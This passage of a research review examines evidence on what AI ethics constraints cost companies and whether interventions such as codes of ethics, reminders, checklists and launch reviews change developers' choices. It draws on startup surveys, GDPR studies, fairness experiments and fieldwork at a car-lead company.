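Companies could then check some of the answers about ethical concerns against their launch review records. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used a similar check to study how product managers at Microsoft use AI in their own work. The researchers emailed 5,111 managers and got 885 replies (17%). Of those who replied, 731 shared data on how often they used the tools, so their answers could be compared with their actual use. Launch review records would omit concerns that people raised only in conversation. Employees might also be less honest if they knew their employer could match their answers to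 their names, so an outside researcher would have to hold the data.

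## Company data on what ethical limits cost

Product teams often resist ethical constraints because they expect to lose time, data or customers, but practitioners who describe these losses rarely quantify them. Kemell and Vakkuri, who study AI ethics in software companies, write that the cost of AI ethics to a company remains unclear. Data on startups, investments, apps and models now cover part of that cost. Some constraints cause large losses and others almost none, but researchers have hardly studied launch delays, the loss that product teams argue about most.

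### What AI startups gave up

Startups are a good place to study what companies lose by setting ethical limits, because a startup may have no product without a particular dataset, while a large company can usually absorb the loss of a dataset or a customer. *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) reports a survey of AI startups that ran from January to March 2021. Of the 3,790 startups contacted, 225 (6%) replied. The main analysis covers 160 companies, of which 58% had written ethical principles for AI.

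The researchers asked companies with ethical principles whether following them had ever led the company to give up money, data, staff or time. Of all 160 companies, 23% had turned down business, 21% had stopped using some training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. Among only the companies with principles, the shares were roughly 40%, 35% and 11%. More than half of these companies had taken at least one of these steps, which is some evidence that such principles are not only for show.

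Startups that worked with another technology firm to get data were more likely to have taken each of these steps, by 23 percentage points for turning down business, 15 for dropping data and 10 for dismissing someone. Bessen and colleagues suggest that large technology firms may prefer partners with principles, to limit their liability, or may pass their norms on to startups. But the survey question covered technology firms in general, and in a later round only about a third of the startups with such a relationship had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

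Startups with experience of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) were also 18 percentage points more likely to have dropped training data. This result is partly circular, because startups could count as experienced if they had deleted data to comply with the GDPR. A single deletion could therefore count as both GDPR experience and dropped training data.

With so few replies, the companies that answered may differ from those that didn't. Bessen and colleagues tried to correct for this with a two-step method from the economist James Heckman. They first estimated from each company's age and location how likely it was to reply; Californian startups, for example, were much less likely to. They then calculated for each company:

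λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

Here z is the company's predicted tendency to reply, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which equals the predicted chance of a reply. A startup with a 6% chance of replying has a λ of about 2.0, and one with a 1% chance has a λ of about 2.7. A company that replies despite a low predicted chance probably has some unrecorded reason, such as an interest in ethics, and λ estimates how strong that reason is. Including λ in the analysis is supposed to separate the influence of that reason from the influence of recorded factors, such as having a data partner.

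The method works well only if some factor affects whether a company replies but is unrelated to its ethics. Age and location are doubtful choices, since a Californian startup may also have different customers and lawyers. The correction also applies only to comparisons between companies, so the 58% is still the raw share among those that answered.

Bessen and colleagues also reweighted the sample so that startups with and without principles were similar in age, size and whether they had US headquarters. But to learn whether technology partners encourage costly steps, they would have needed to match startups with partners to startups without them. Even then, a survey taken at one moment can't show whether a partner demanded principles or picked a startup that already had them.

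The larger problem for measuring cost is that the answers were yes or no, so a startup that deleted one old spreadsheet counts the same as one that threw away its main dataset. Nobody asked what happened to the product afterwards. The companies that would lose the most from restraint may also be the least likely to try it, since startups without principles more often called data the most important resource in their market.

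### Money, customers and the appearance of accuracy

In the conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), Bessen and colleagues also report that startups with principles were more likely to seek expert advice and more diverse training data. Impink's *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (2024) reports on a larger survey, to which 376 of 4,593 companies replied. Startups with written principles didn't attract more funding later, but those that had dropped data, turned down business or hired programmers from minorities did.

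Investors may have taken these actions as a sign of good management, since anyone can write principles but refusing a customer costs money. Or perhaps the startups with the best prospects were the ones that could afford to refuse customers. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022), one entrepreneur called being able to decline investors' money "a luxury", which makes the second explanation more plausible.

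Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young US startups. Some picked investors who shared their values, and one, who had refused clients' requests on ethical grounds, wanted backers who were willing to lose some sales. Several preferred crowdfunding because it left them in control of the business. They worried that venture capital firms, which invest in the hope of very fast growth, would impose timelines too short for careful AI development.

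Rigour could also make a product look worse. One entrepreneur said that customers and investors want to see at least 90% accuracy and don't think about what the number measures. A company whose model has the right answer in its top three guesses 84% of the time might therefore count the top five and report 91%. Another entrepreneur had used varied data so that his model would work in more settings, but it then compared badly with competitors' models, which used more uniform data.

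The landlords' repair assistant could have the same problem. It catches 93.4% of urgent calls overall, but a rival with an identical model could test only on native speakers and advertise 95%. The company with the more honest test would look worse even though its product was just as good. This disadvantage arises because customers can't check the companies' claims, and a shared test set would remove most of it.

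Some entrepreneurs thought fairness helped them sell, because international clients need products that work for diverse users. Others thought racial bias was irrelevant to their models or mattered only in fields like healthcare and finance. Most approved of privacy law, and some considered it an advantage over slower competitors. They were less happy with the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices. One company moved away from AI products that the interviewee thought could save lives, partly because approval was so difficult. If she was right, the difficulty of getting approval may have harmed patients too.

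### What privacy law did to startups and apps

Researchers can measure the cost of ethical limits better by studying a new law than by surveying companies, because a law constrains many companies at once, whether or not they care about ethics. The costs of a law differ somewhat from those of voluntary limits, since a company that sets its own limits can choose cheap ones. Economists have studied the GDPR, which became enforceable in May 2018, more than any other limit on data use.

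*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares investment in young technology companies in Europe with investment in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the regulation took effect. Relative to the others, European companies made fewer deals and raised less money, and newer companies and those that relied on data did worst. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026), a critical review of this research, puts the relative drop in monthly deals at 22% to 25% across this and related papers. Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so the drop is relative to the growth researchers would otherwise have expected.

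Much depends on that expectation. Suppose monthly deals in data-heavy industries start at 100 in both regions, then fall to 90 in Europe and rise to 110 in the United States. Europe has 18% fewer deals than it would have had with American growth. But if deals in other industries also start at 100 and go to 95 in Europe and 105 in the United States, Europe is about 10% behind there too, probably for reasons other than privacy law. Allowing for this leaves a decline of about 10% specific to data-heavy industries.

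The investment research has moved towards this stricter comparison. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, June 2025) reported that European deals led by US investors fell by about 21% relative to deals in US companies. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, which could have been chance. A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues also compares industries more and less exposed to the law. In the more exposed European industries, it found a relative decline of 19.2% for funding rounds with US investors but no EU ones. In the June version, two authors acknowledged support from an organisation called Data Catalyst.

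The effect on investment therefore still appears in a better test, at least for some American funding. But some of the missing investment would have gone to companies that planned to use personal data in ways the law exists to prevent, so society did not necessarily lose the same amount.

The finding that the GDPR sharply reduced the supply of apps has held up less well. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the arrival of new ones. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law applied, and Apple's store saw no similar drop. Martin and von Grafenstein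 agree that this casts serious doubt on the result.

Google's clear-out can't account for all the apps that disappeared. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. According to the NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary from the US research organisation that published their paper, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The apps that disappeared from the store had a combined market share of only about 3.3%. Losing a future success that nobody launched would be more serious, but such losses are much harder to count.

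### Fewer inventions or different ones?

Estimates of the GDPR's effect on innovation vary with who conducts the survey. Martin and von Grafenstein report that in a 2024 survey by Bitkom, a digital industry association, 52% of German companies said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. ZEW, an economic research institute, found that the GDPR hindered or prevented AI use at 24% of German information-economy firms. The surveys used different questions and samples, but Bitkom's members would also benefit from looser rules.

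The effect appears smaller in sales figures. Researchers who analysed ZEW's data up to 2020 found no drop in total innovation. Sales from products that were new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales from products that were new only to the company rose by 1.8%. They considered this similar to the Porter hypothesis, with companies finding improvements while they reorganised their data. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that companies may instead have changed products to comply with the law, and that customers saw no reason to pay more for them.

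European firms' AI patents changed in a similar way. After the GDPR, patents for methods that need little data rose by 1.6% and patents for methods that need a lot of data fell by 1.5%, while AI patents as a whole fell by 1.1%. Martin and von Grafenstein had expected modest effects at most, but they conclude that the GDPR has significantly reduced innovation in Europe. They rely heavily on surveys and on reports from medical researchers because they found few rigorous measurements of innovation itself.

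Privacy limits also hurt some companies more than others. Martin and von Grafenstein discuss research on California's privacy law in which companies selling voice AI did better if they already had plenty of their own data, because the law restricted trade in data. The repair company would be at a disadvantage because it has few recordings of non-native speakers and would have to get them from somebody else. A rule that protects callers' privacy could therefore make it more expensive to treat them fairly.

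Ethical limits seem to hold back releases of the most capable models less than they used to. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. In the first five months of 2026, the companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. By then they had larger compliance teams and more to gain from selling everywhere, and regulators had clarified some of the rules, which is the only one of these changes that would also help a small startup.

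### Do fairer models lose accuracy?

Engineers often assume that making a model fairer will make it less accurate. In theory, adding a fairness condition to a model that is already as accurate as possible can only reduce its accuracy or leave it the same, and the size of any loss has to be measured.

In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2021), Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer. They used data from education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, where a programme can help only a limited number of people and a model ranks who needs help most. They adjusted each group's cut-off so that the programme would reach a similar share of those in need in every group. Fairness improved substantially, and the loss of accuracy was negligible.

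A hypothetical school programme shows how this can happen. It has 100 places for students who are likely to drop out. Of the students who would drop out without help, 120 are in group A and 40 are in group B. The model's top 100 has 80 students from group A, of whom 60 would drop out without help, and 20 from group B, of whom 12 would. The programme reaches 50% of the students who need help in group A but only 30% in group B, and 72 of its 100 places go to students who need them.

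The school now moves ten places from group A to group B. The ten students who lose their places had the lowest scores of those selected in group A, and six of them would have dropped out. Of the ten students who replace them, five would have dropped out. The programme reaches 45% of those in need in group A and 42.5% in group B, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2.5. In total, 71 places go to students who need them, one fewer than before. The loss is small because the school only swaps students near the cut-off, whose risks are similar.

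The loss is larger when the groups' risks near the cut-off differ a lot, and its size also depends on the definition of fairness. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a considerable trade-off between public safety and several definitions of fairness in data on defendants in Broward County, Florida.

Later work supports the simple method that Rodolfa and colleagues used. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), by André Cruz and Moritz Hardt, compared thousands of models and found that adjusting cut-offs after training balanced accuracy and fairness at least as well as the more complicated methods they could test. But the adjustment requires knowing each person's group, and treating groups differently may be illegal in areas such as hiring and lending.

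These results come from models that score people, so they don't carry over directly to chatbots and image generators. The equivalent loss in those products is usually that a filter blocks harmless requests, as happened when Microsoft tightened the child safety filter on its image generator.

New cut-offs wouldn't fix the repair assistant either, because most of its extra mistakes with non-native speakers come from garbled transcripts. Fixing it would take new recordings and ten weeks of work, but would make it more accurate overall as well as fairer.

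### Does responsible AI pay?

If ethical constraints often cost little, companies might even profit from them, and investors increasingly say they expect this. In *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*, Fehlinger (2025) reported that 75% of surveyed institutions that invest in venture funds saw harm from data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. In Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey*, nine in ten venture investors saw a financial opportunity in responsible AI. The institute, which promotes responsible technology, helped run both surveys. Neither survey tracked what the investors did with their money.

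EY, which sells governance advice, surveyed nearly 1,000 senior executives in 2025 and found that companies with more measures for responsible AI more often reported higher revenue and savings from AI. Even if every executive answered accurately, the survey can't show that better governance produces better sales or the reverse, because well-run companies probably have both.

Cao and Kretschmer (2026), in *Regulation as opportunity*, studied the financial results of large US lenders and payment companies. They found that companies with more business in Europe, and so more exposure to the GDPR, had larger increases in revenue and operating income after the law arrived. These companies also invested more in AI, according to Martin and von Grafenstein's account of the research. This is probably because the law forced them to put their data in order, which they had been postponing and which AI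 systems also require.

Martin and von Grafenstein point out that the sample was only 11 companies, all American and among the richest in the world. These companies could use the GDPR as a reason to modernise while still operating under looser rules at home. A European startup has less old data to clean up and no home market with looser rules.

None of this research tracks an AI product's sales after a company decides to hold it back or change it. A firm could use its own records to compare sales of products that passed launch review unchanged with sales of similar products that reviewers sent back. It would also have to count avoided incidents, which may be the main benefit.

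### The price of a late launch

Interviewees most often blame deadlines, but researchers studying companies have measured almost every effect of ethical limits except delay. Economists have measured lost investment, and computer scientists have measured losses in accuracy, which were often small. The belief that a late launch would be ruinous is still an assumption, and a team can easily misjudge the loss by a factor of ten or more.

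Suppose each of the repair company's two customers has agreed to pay £2,000 a week from the planned launch until a fixed date three years later. Together, the contracts are worth £624,000. If both customers accept a ten-week delay, the company loses £40,000 in fees. If one accepts the delay and the other leaves for the competitor, it loses £332,000, and if both leave, it loses the full £624,000. The product manager who says the company can't afford a ten-week delay may be assuming that both would leave, but she could ask them.

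## Experiments and trials of ways to change developers' choices

Companies use codes of ethics, reminders, training and checklists to make developers more careful. Interviews and surveys can show whether developers like these measures, but rarely whether they work, because developers who adopt them tend to differ from those who don't.

Suppose 200 teams, each building one product, can choose whether to use a fairness checklist that has no effect. Half the teams have careful managers, and 10% of their products ship with a serious flaw. The other half have hurried managers, and 30% of their products do. If 80 of the careful managers and 20 of the hurried ones choose the checklist, 14% of the products built with it will have a serious flaw, compared with 26% of the rest, so the checklist will appear to have nearly halved the rate of serious flaws. If the company instead assigns the checklist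 by coin toss, both groups will have about the same share of careful managers and a flaw rate of around 20%.

Random assignment balances the groups, on average, even for differences that nobody thought to measure. But researchers can rarely randomize real product launches, and controlled experiments with AI practitioners are scarce, so much of the evidence comes from students and job applicants, and from hypothetical decisions.

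### A professional code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code changes what people decide, in a study of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

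Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 short invented scenarios by choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. In one, a developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

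The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. The hard drive vignette left little room for improvement, since 84% of professionals chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code. There was far more room in a vignette resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 43% were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

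However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. On a vignette about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code picked the first action, compared with 59% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −6 to +31 percentage points, which is consistent with the code having no effect or changing the choices of nearly a third of the developers.

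McNamara and colleagues made 22 comparisons, 11 for students and 11 for professionals, and no difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The biggest gap was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of professionals with the code and 50% without it chose the first action. It would be just as wrong to single out this vignette because it is the most encouraging.

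Because the control group also read about strong ethical standards, the experiment can't show what happens at a company that never mentions ethics. It also couldn't test whether a code helps engineers resist their managers' requests, because participants only answered a questionnaire. An engineer who refuses to build something can point to the code, and her manager may find it awkward to overrule her. McNamara and colleagues report that in other professions, several experiments found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no effect.

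One unplanned result looks more promising. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 would. But the experiment didn't control who knew about the scandal. Students who follow the news may also be more cautious, or may have recognised which answer would look bad. A much better test would give half the students an article about the scandal, then ask all of them about a different kind of deception.

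### Better data, a reminder or technical advice

The largest experiment on how engineers build AI measured their algorithms rather than their intentions. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 engineers to build algorithms that predict people's maths scores from the kind of information found on a job application. Most were taking a machine learning course at a large university and did the work as graded homework, though 31% of the course participants had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company. Another 60 were freelancers hired online. Each algorithm predicted scores for 20,000 people whose real results the researchers knew, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

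The biased data in the experiment had a realistic selection problem that worked against women, similar to the problem that arises when a company has performance records only for the people it hired. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | Comparison group |
| Representative | None | Less biased predictions, with a third of the benefit coming through greater effort |
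| Biased | Reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they varied less |
| Biased | Reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting the data | Less bias from engineers who understood the advice, but most didn't follow it |

The training data had the largest effect. Engineers with representative data also spent more hours on their algorithms and responded more strongly to rewards, probably because an extra hour of work achieved more. About two-thirds of the reduction in bias from better data came from the data itself, and the rest came from the engineers' additional effort. This suggests that, for the landlords' repair assistant, recordings from a third landlord might have reduced bias more than a lecture on fairness.

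The reminder's effect is easy to misread, because predictions can become more accurate without becoming fairer. Statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and four engineers' algorithms predict 220, 240, 260 and 280. The average is 250, so the bias is −10, the variance is 500 and the average squared error is 600. After a reminder, the engineers work more carefully, and the predictions become 235, 245, 255 and 265. The average squared error drops to 225, but the average prediction is still 250, so the algorithms underestimate her score by as much as before on average.

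According to Cowgill and colleagues, the real reminder improved accuracy mainly in this way. A company that measured only total error would conclude that the reminder had made hiring fairer. Still, a reminder costs almost nothing, and a smaller error helps someone whose algorithmic score was badly wrong, whatever reduced it.

The technical advice was more disappointing. Engineers who understood it reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Those who understood the advice may have been better engineers to begin with, so it may not fully explain their success. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) suspected in their registered plan for the trial that programmers might ignore such guidance or apply it incorrectly. AI coding agents could now apply the correction for them, which may make this failure less common,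 but an engineer would still have to ask for it and recognise a bad result.

The four-page summary of the trial gives the direction of the effects of the reminder and the advice but not their size, so a company can't use it to work out how much better data it would have to give up before a reminder became the better choice.

The researchers also asked whether some engineers wrote less biased code than others. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias did so. But engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman worked better than averaging those of two men. When two equally accurate models each have an error variance of V, and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of the two has a variance of:

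V × (1 + r) ÷ 2

If V is 100, the variance is 90 at a correlation of 0.8 and 70 at a correlation of 0.4. So a mixed team can build a better model even if its members are no less biased than anyone else. But the benefit depends on combining separate predictions, and most product teams build one model together.

A more serious limit of the experiment as a guide to product teams is that it rewarded engineers for fixing the bias. Students earned grades, and freelancers earned prizes, for accuracy on a representative population. In the multitask model, the problem arises when an employer rewards features and can't measure this kind of work. The trial shows how well engineers deal with bias when someone rewards them for it, but it doesn't test whether they would give up a launch bonus to do so.

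### Arguments put to managers

The arguments that ethics specialists use to persuade managers can backfire. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) ran two survey experiments, each with about 500 US adults who had management experience. Participants decided whether a company should adopt AI for hiring and for lending. In both cases, the AI treated men and women, or racial groups, unequally, but less so than the human process it would replace.

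In one of the experiments, a third of the participants read an article arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable, a third read one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people, and the rest read neither. The first article lowered recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a manager from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile. The second raised them by 0.19. Readers of the first article also expected more lawsuits and bad publicity, which fits what specialists said in interviews about the influence of legal risk.

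A specialist who wants a company to fix its AI may therefore persuade it to drop the AI and keep a worse process. This happened in the experiment even though the researchers also asked managers to imagine six months of engineering work on the problem. If human dispatchers miss more of the urgent calls from non-native speakers than the repair assistant does, cancelling the assistant would leave those tenants worse off.

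Showing managers how the existing process performed made them more favourable to the AI. When people had to click to see that comparison, the pessimistic article seemed to make them less interested in it. A launch review could avoid this by showing the figures for the old and new processes side by side.

The other experiment suggests that an argument's presentation can sway managers even when its content stays the same. Participants read an expert's report for or against the AI, and some got a version that repeated its points in mathematical notation and credited them to a physicist instead of a sociologist. This version added no new arguments, but it lowered recommendations by another 0.21 standard deviations when the report was critical and raised them by 0.27 when it was favourable. Both ethics specialists and product teams that want to launch could use this technique.

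Nobody in these surveys had money or a career at stake, and fewer than half of the participants said they made, or might make, such decisions at work. So the experiments are better evidence of which arguments get managers' attention than of what a company would do.

### Hurry, accountability and welcome results

Researchers seem to have run very few randomised studies of deadlines in AI development, but a well-known social psychology experiment tested how hurry affects people's willingness to help. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a talk, telling some that they had plenty of time and others that they were late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those in the greatest hurry.

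The groups were tiny, so the percentages are imprecise. The students also had only seconds to notice the problem, while a product team has weeks to think about one. But the experiment shows that being rushed can change what people do without changing their values. This could explain why developers who feel responsible for their products still release them with known faults.

There is more experimental work on accountability, much of it also from outside technology. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed it in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think hardest when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this after making up their minds tend to put their effort into defending their decision. If this carries over to AI products,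 a launch review three weeks before release may mostly lead developers to defend choices they have already made. A reviewer might get better answers by asking an engineer to justify her choice of recordings before she makes it.

A welcome result can also stop people from checking. Ferman and Finamor (2025) ran an experiment within a coding test for applicants to research posts at a large international economic organisation. They randomised whether a particular simple error would lead to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants who made the error were almost 20% more likely to catch it when the result was unexpected. For example, if half of them caught it when the result was expected, nearly 60% would catch it when the result was unexpected.

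The test had nothing to do with ethics, and the applicants were trying to impress an employer. But the repair team was in a similar position, because nobody had a reason to look for a mistake once the assistant's overall miss rate met its target. A team could counter this by deciding in advance which comparisons it will run, such as miss rates by accent, and running them even when the main figure looks good.

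### Training, checklists and prompts

Experiments on workplace training give some reason to be cautious about one-off ethics courses. *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training* (2018) reports a large field experiment at an international organisation, where a short online course changed some attitudes towards women and racial minorities but had limited effects on behaviour. Ethics training for engineers may work better if it teaches a specific task, such as comparing error rates between groups, and if the engineers then have time to do it.

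Researchers have tested ethics tools for AI developers mainly by asking people to use them and describe the experience. For *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (2019), Vakkuri and Kemell followed five teams of Finnish undergraduates as each team spent ten weeks designing a futuristic product. The course required them to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics. Users describe a problem, list possible solutions, work out whom each would affect and which values it would uphold or violate, and then make and defend a decision.

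All five teams criticized the method. They cared more about finishing on time, producing something workable and beating the other teams, priorities fairly similar to a company's. One team said RESOLVEDD was "just there in the background" and that they remembered it only after designing something. They found it more helpful to discuss ethical issues among themselves, and then forced their conclusions into the nine steps to meet the requirement.

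Even so, the method left a written record of decisions and the reasons for them. It also gave students an accepted occasion to discuss how people might misuse their inventions. One team considered what could happen if someone else got hold of its product and decided to register each owner biometrically so that nobody else could use it. This changed the design, although the product was only a concept and biometric registration creates its own privacy problem.

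Vakkuri and Kemell concluded that even a compulsory tool makes developers act more responsibly, and that the effect ends when the pressure to use it ends. Their evidence for both claims is weak. They interviewed each team only once, after the course, and had no comparison group, so the students might have had the same discussions if they had just been told to talk about ethics for an hour. No team wanted to keep using the method, but the researchers didn't follow the students into later projects.

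Tools may work better if practitioners help design them. Michael Madaio and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). The practitioners thought the checklist could turn improvised checks into a regular process and support employees who were raising fairness issues alone. They also worried that teams would tick the boxes without thinking.

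A general checklist still needs adapting to each product. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio and other colleagues asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt the checklist to their own work. Adapting it gave people a shared vocabulary for fairness, but it also created extra work that nobody was clearly responsible for. For example, the repair team can't use an item about testing the system on relevant groups until someone decides that accent is relevant. Making that decision is most of the useful work, and ticking the item afterwards adds little. Both studies examined what practitioners need from a checklist and didn't measure whether products built with one were fairer.

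*Farsight* (2024), by Zijie Wang and colleagues, describes a tool for people who make AI applications by writing instructions to a language model. The tool works in the place where they already write those instructions. As someone writes, it displays news stories about related AI failures and suggests who might use the application, whom it might affect and what could go wrong. Users can edit the suggestions and add their own.

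In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying possible harms on their own after using Farsight, and they found it more useful than existing resources. The improvement is stronger evidence than their opinion of the tool, because they had to show what they had learned. But the study measured the harms people could name, not what they later built or refused to build. Developers who list possible harms may feel that they have dealt with them without changing what they build.

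Most of these tools help developers notice problems, but none gives developers more time or authority to solve them. Deng and colleagues cite research by Voria and others which found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially at companies that explicitly supported learning and using the tools. That support may make the tools work, or it may just be common at companies that would have tested their products anyway.

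### How to test a launch review

Large companies such as Microsoft already do enough launch reviews to run a proper experiment. They could compare different kinds of review, since abolishing reviews for half of their products would be unethical. Any product that might kill someone, including the repair assistant, should stay out of the trial and get the strictest review available.

A trial could test both the timing of a review and the reviewer's authority. Researchers would randomly assign each team to meet its reviewer either when choosing training data or shortly before release. They would separately randomize whether the reviewer can delay the launch or only give advice. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning single products, because a team will probably apply what it learns from an early review to its next product too.

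The main outcome should be the share of products with a serious flaw, under a definition the researchers set beforehand. Outside testers would run the same tests on every product without knowing which kind of review it had received. Counting the problems that reviewers report wouldn't work, since a better reviewer finds more of them. The researchers would also have to keep cancelled products in their records, because a review that led teams to cancel difficult but valuable projects could otherwise appear to have improved quality.

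A trial like this could also measure what companies lose when reviews delay a launch. For each product, researchers would record how many weeks the review added, what it changed in the product, which customers left and how much the product earned over the next two years. If early reviews prevented flaws without delaying launches, product teams would have little reason to resist them.

For two groups of equal size, the number of products needed in each is roughly:

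n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of products with serious flaws under the two kinds of review, and the factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If late reviews leave serious flaws in 20% of products and early reviews in 12%, the trial needs 326 products in each group.

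Products from the same team resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number from separate teams. With five products per team and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the trial would need 40% more products, for a total of about 457 in each group, or roughly 180 teams across both groups. The trial can use the same teams to test whether a reviewer's power to delay the launch matters, because half of those with early reviews and half of those with late ones would have a reviewer with that power. If early review helps only when the reviewer has that power, detecting this effect would take many more teams.

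A trial of this size would be too small to show whether a change prevents very rare disasters. To detect a fall from one disaster per 1,000 products to one per 2,000, the company would need about 47,000 products in each group. It could instead plant dangerous faults in practice products and count how many its reviewers find. No customer would be waiting for these products, so the company would also need to know whether reviewers can still stop a release when a customer is waiting.

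## Fieldwork in companies and records left in code

Interviews, surveys and experiments mostly capture what developers say about their work or what they do in an artificial task. Researchers can get closer to real decisions through ethnography, spending weeks or months with a team as it builds something. They can also study the records developers leave in their code, which now include written instructions to AI agents.

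### How a good customer became a credit score above 500

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on fieldwork inside a large US e-commerce and media company, where one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017. That researcher wrote more than 400 pages of notes and interviewed staff over 50 times. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had low credit scores or little credit history. A project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

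The team first had to define lead quality. Some staff thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Because dealers had different approval rules, the team planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

A model can learn to do this only from past approvals. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, since they gained little by doing so. Credit scores strongly affect approval, and CarCorp already had approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the data scientists instead tried to predict scores for the rest.

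These scores came as ranges, and suppliers drew the ranges differently. One might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. They knew this from market research and, to some extent, word of mouth. The model now only had to sort people into two groups, and the goal had changed three times:

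dealers who keep buying → better leads → people a dealer will finance → people with a score above 500

Suppose Dana has a score of 480 and a steady job, and one dealer has often approved people like her. Luis has a score of 520, but the dealers usually turn down people from his area. Under the matching plan, CarCorp sends Dana's details to that dealer, while Luis ranks low everywhere. Under the 500 rule, Luis passes, but CarCorp doesn't send Dana's details to any dealer. Passi and Barocas argue that neither version is clearly fairer, because matching repeats dealers' past prejudices and the cut-off excludes people some dealers would have financed.

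The staff never explicitly debated this. The choice followed from the missing approval data, the price of buying more and the convenience of having two groups. Theories about bonuses and competitors explain why a team might reject a fairness fix, but nobody at CarCorp proposed one, because nobody had noticed a fairness question.

The 500 rule probably never affected a borrower, because CarCorp halted the project after the model did little better than a coin toss on people with scores between 476 and 525. A business analyst later blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, taking the last version of the problem for granted. An interviewer who arrived at that point might have heard only about a technical failure, and never learned that the first plan would have given people like Dana a chance.

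Passi and Barocas chose this project because its changes of definition were especially easy to see, though they noticed similar changes in several others. Practice may also have improved since 2017. Deng and colleagues report that studies from 2024 and 2025 describe many teams looking for bias in their training data while still defining the problem. But a team could check its data carefully and still miss the kind of problem that arose at CarCorp, where the fairness question was about what the model would predict.

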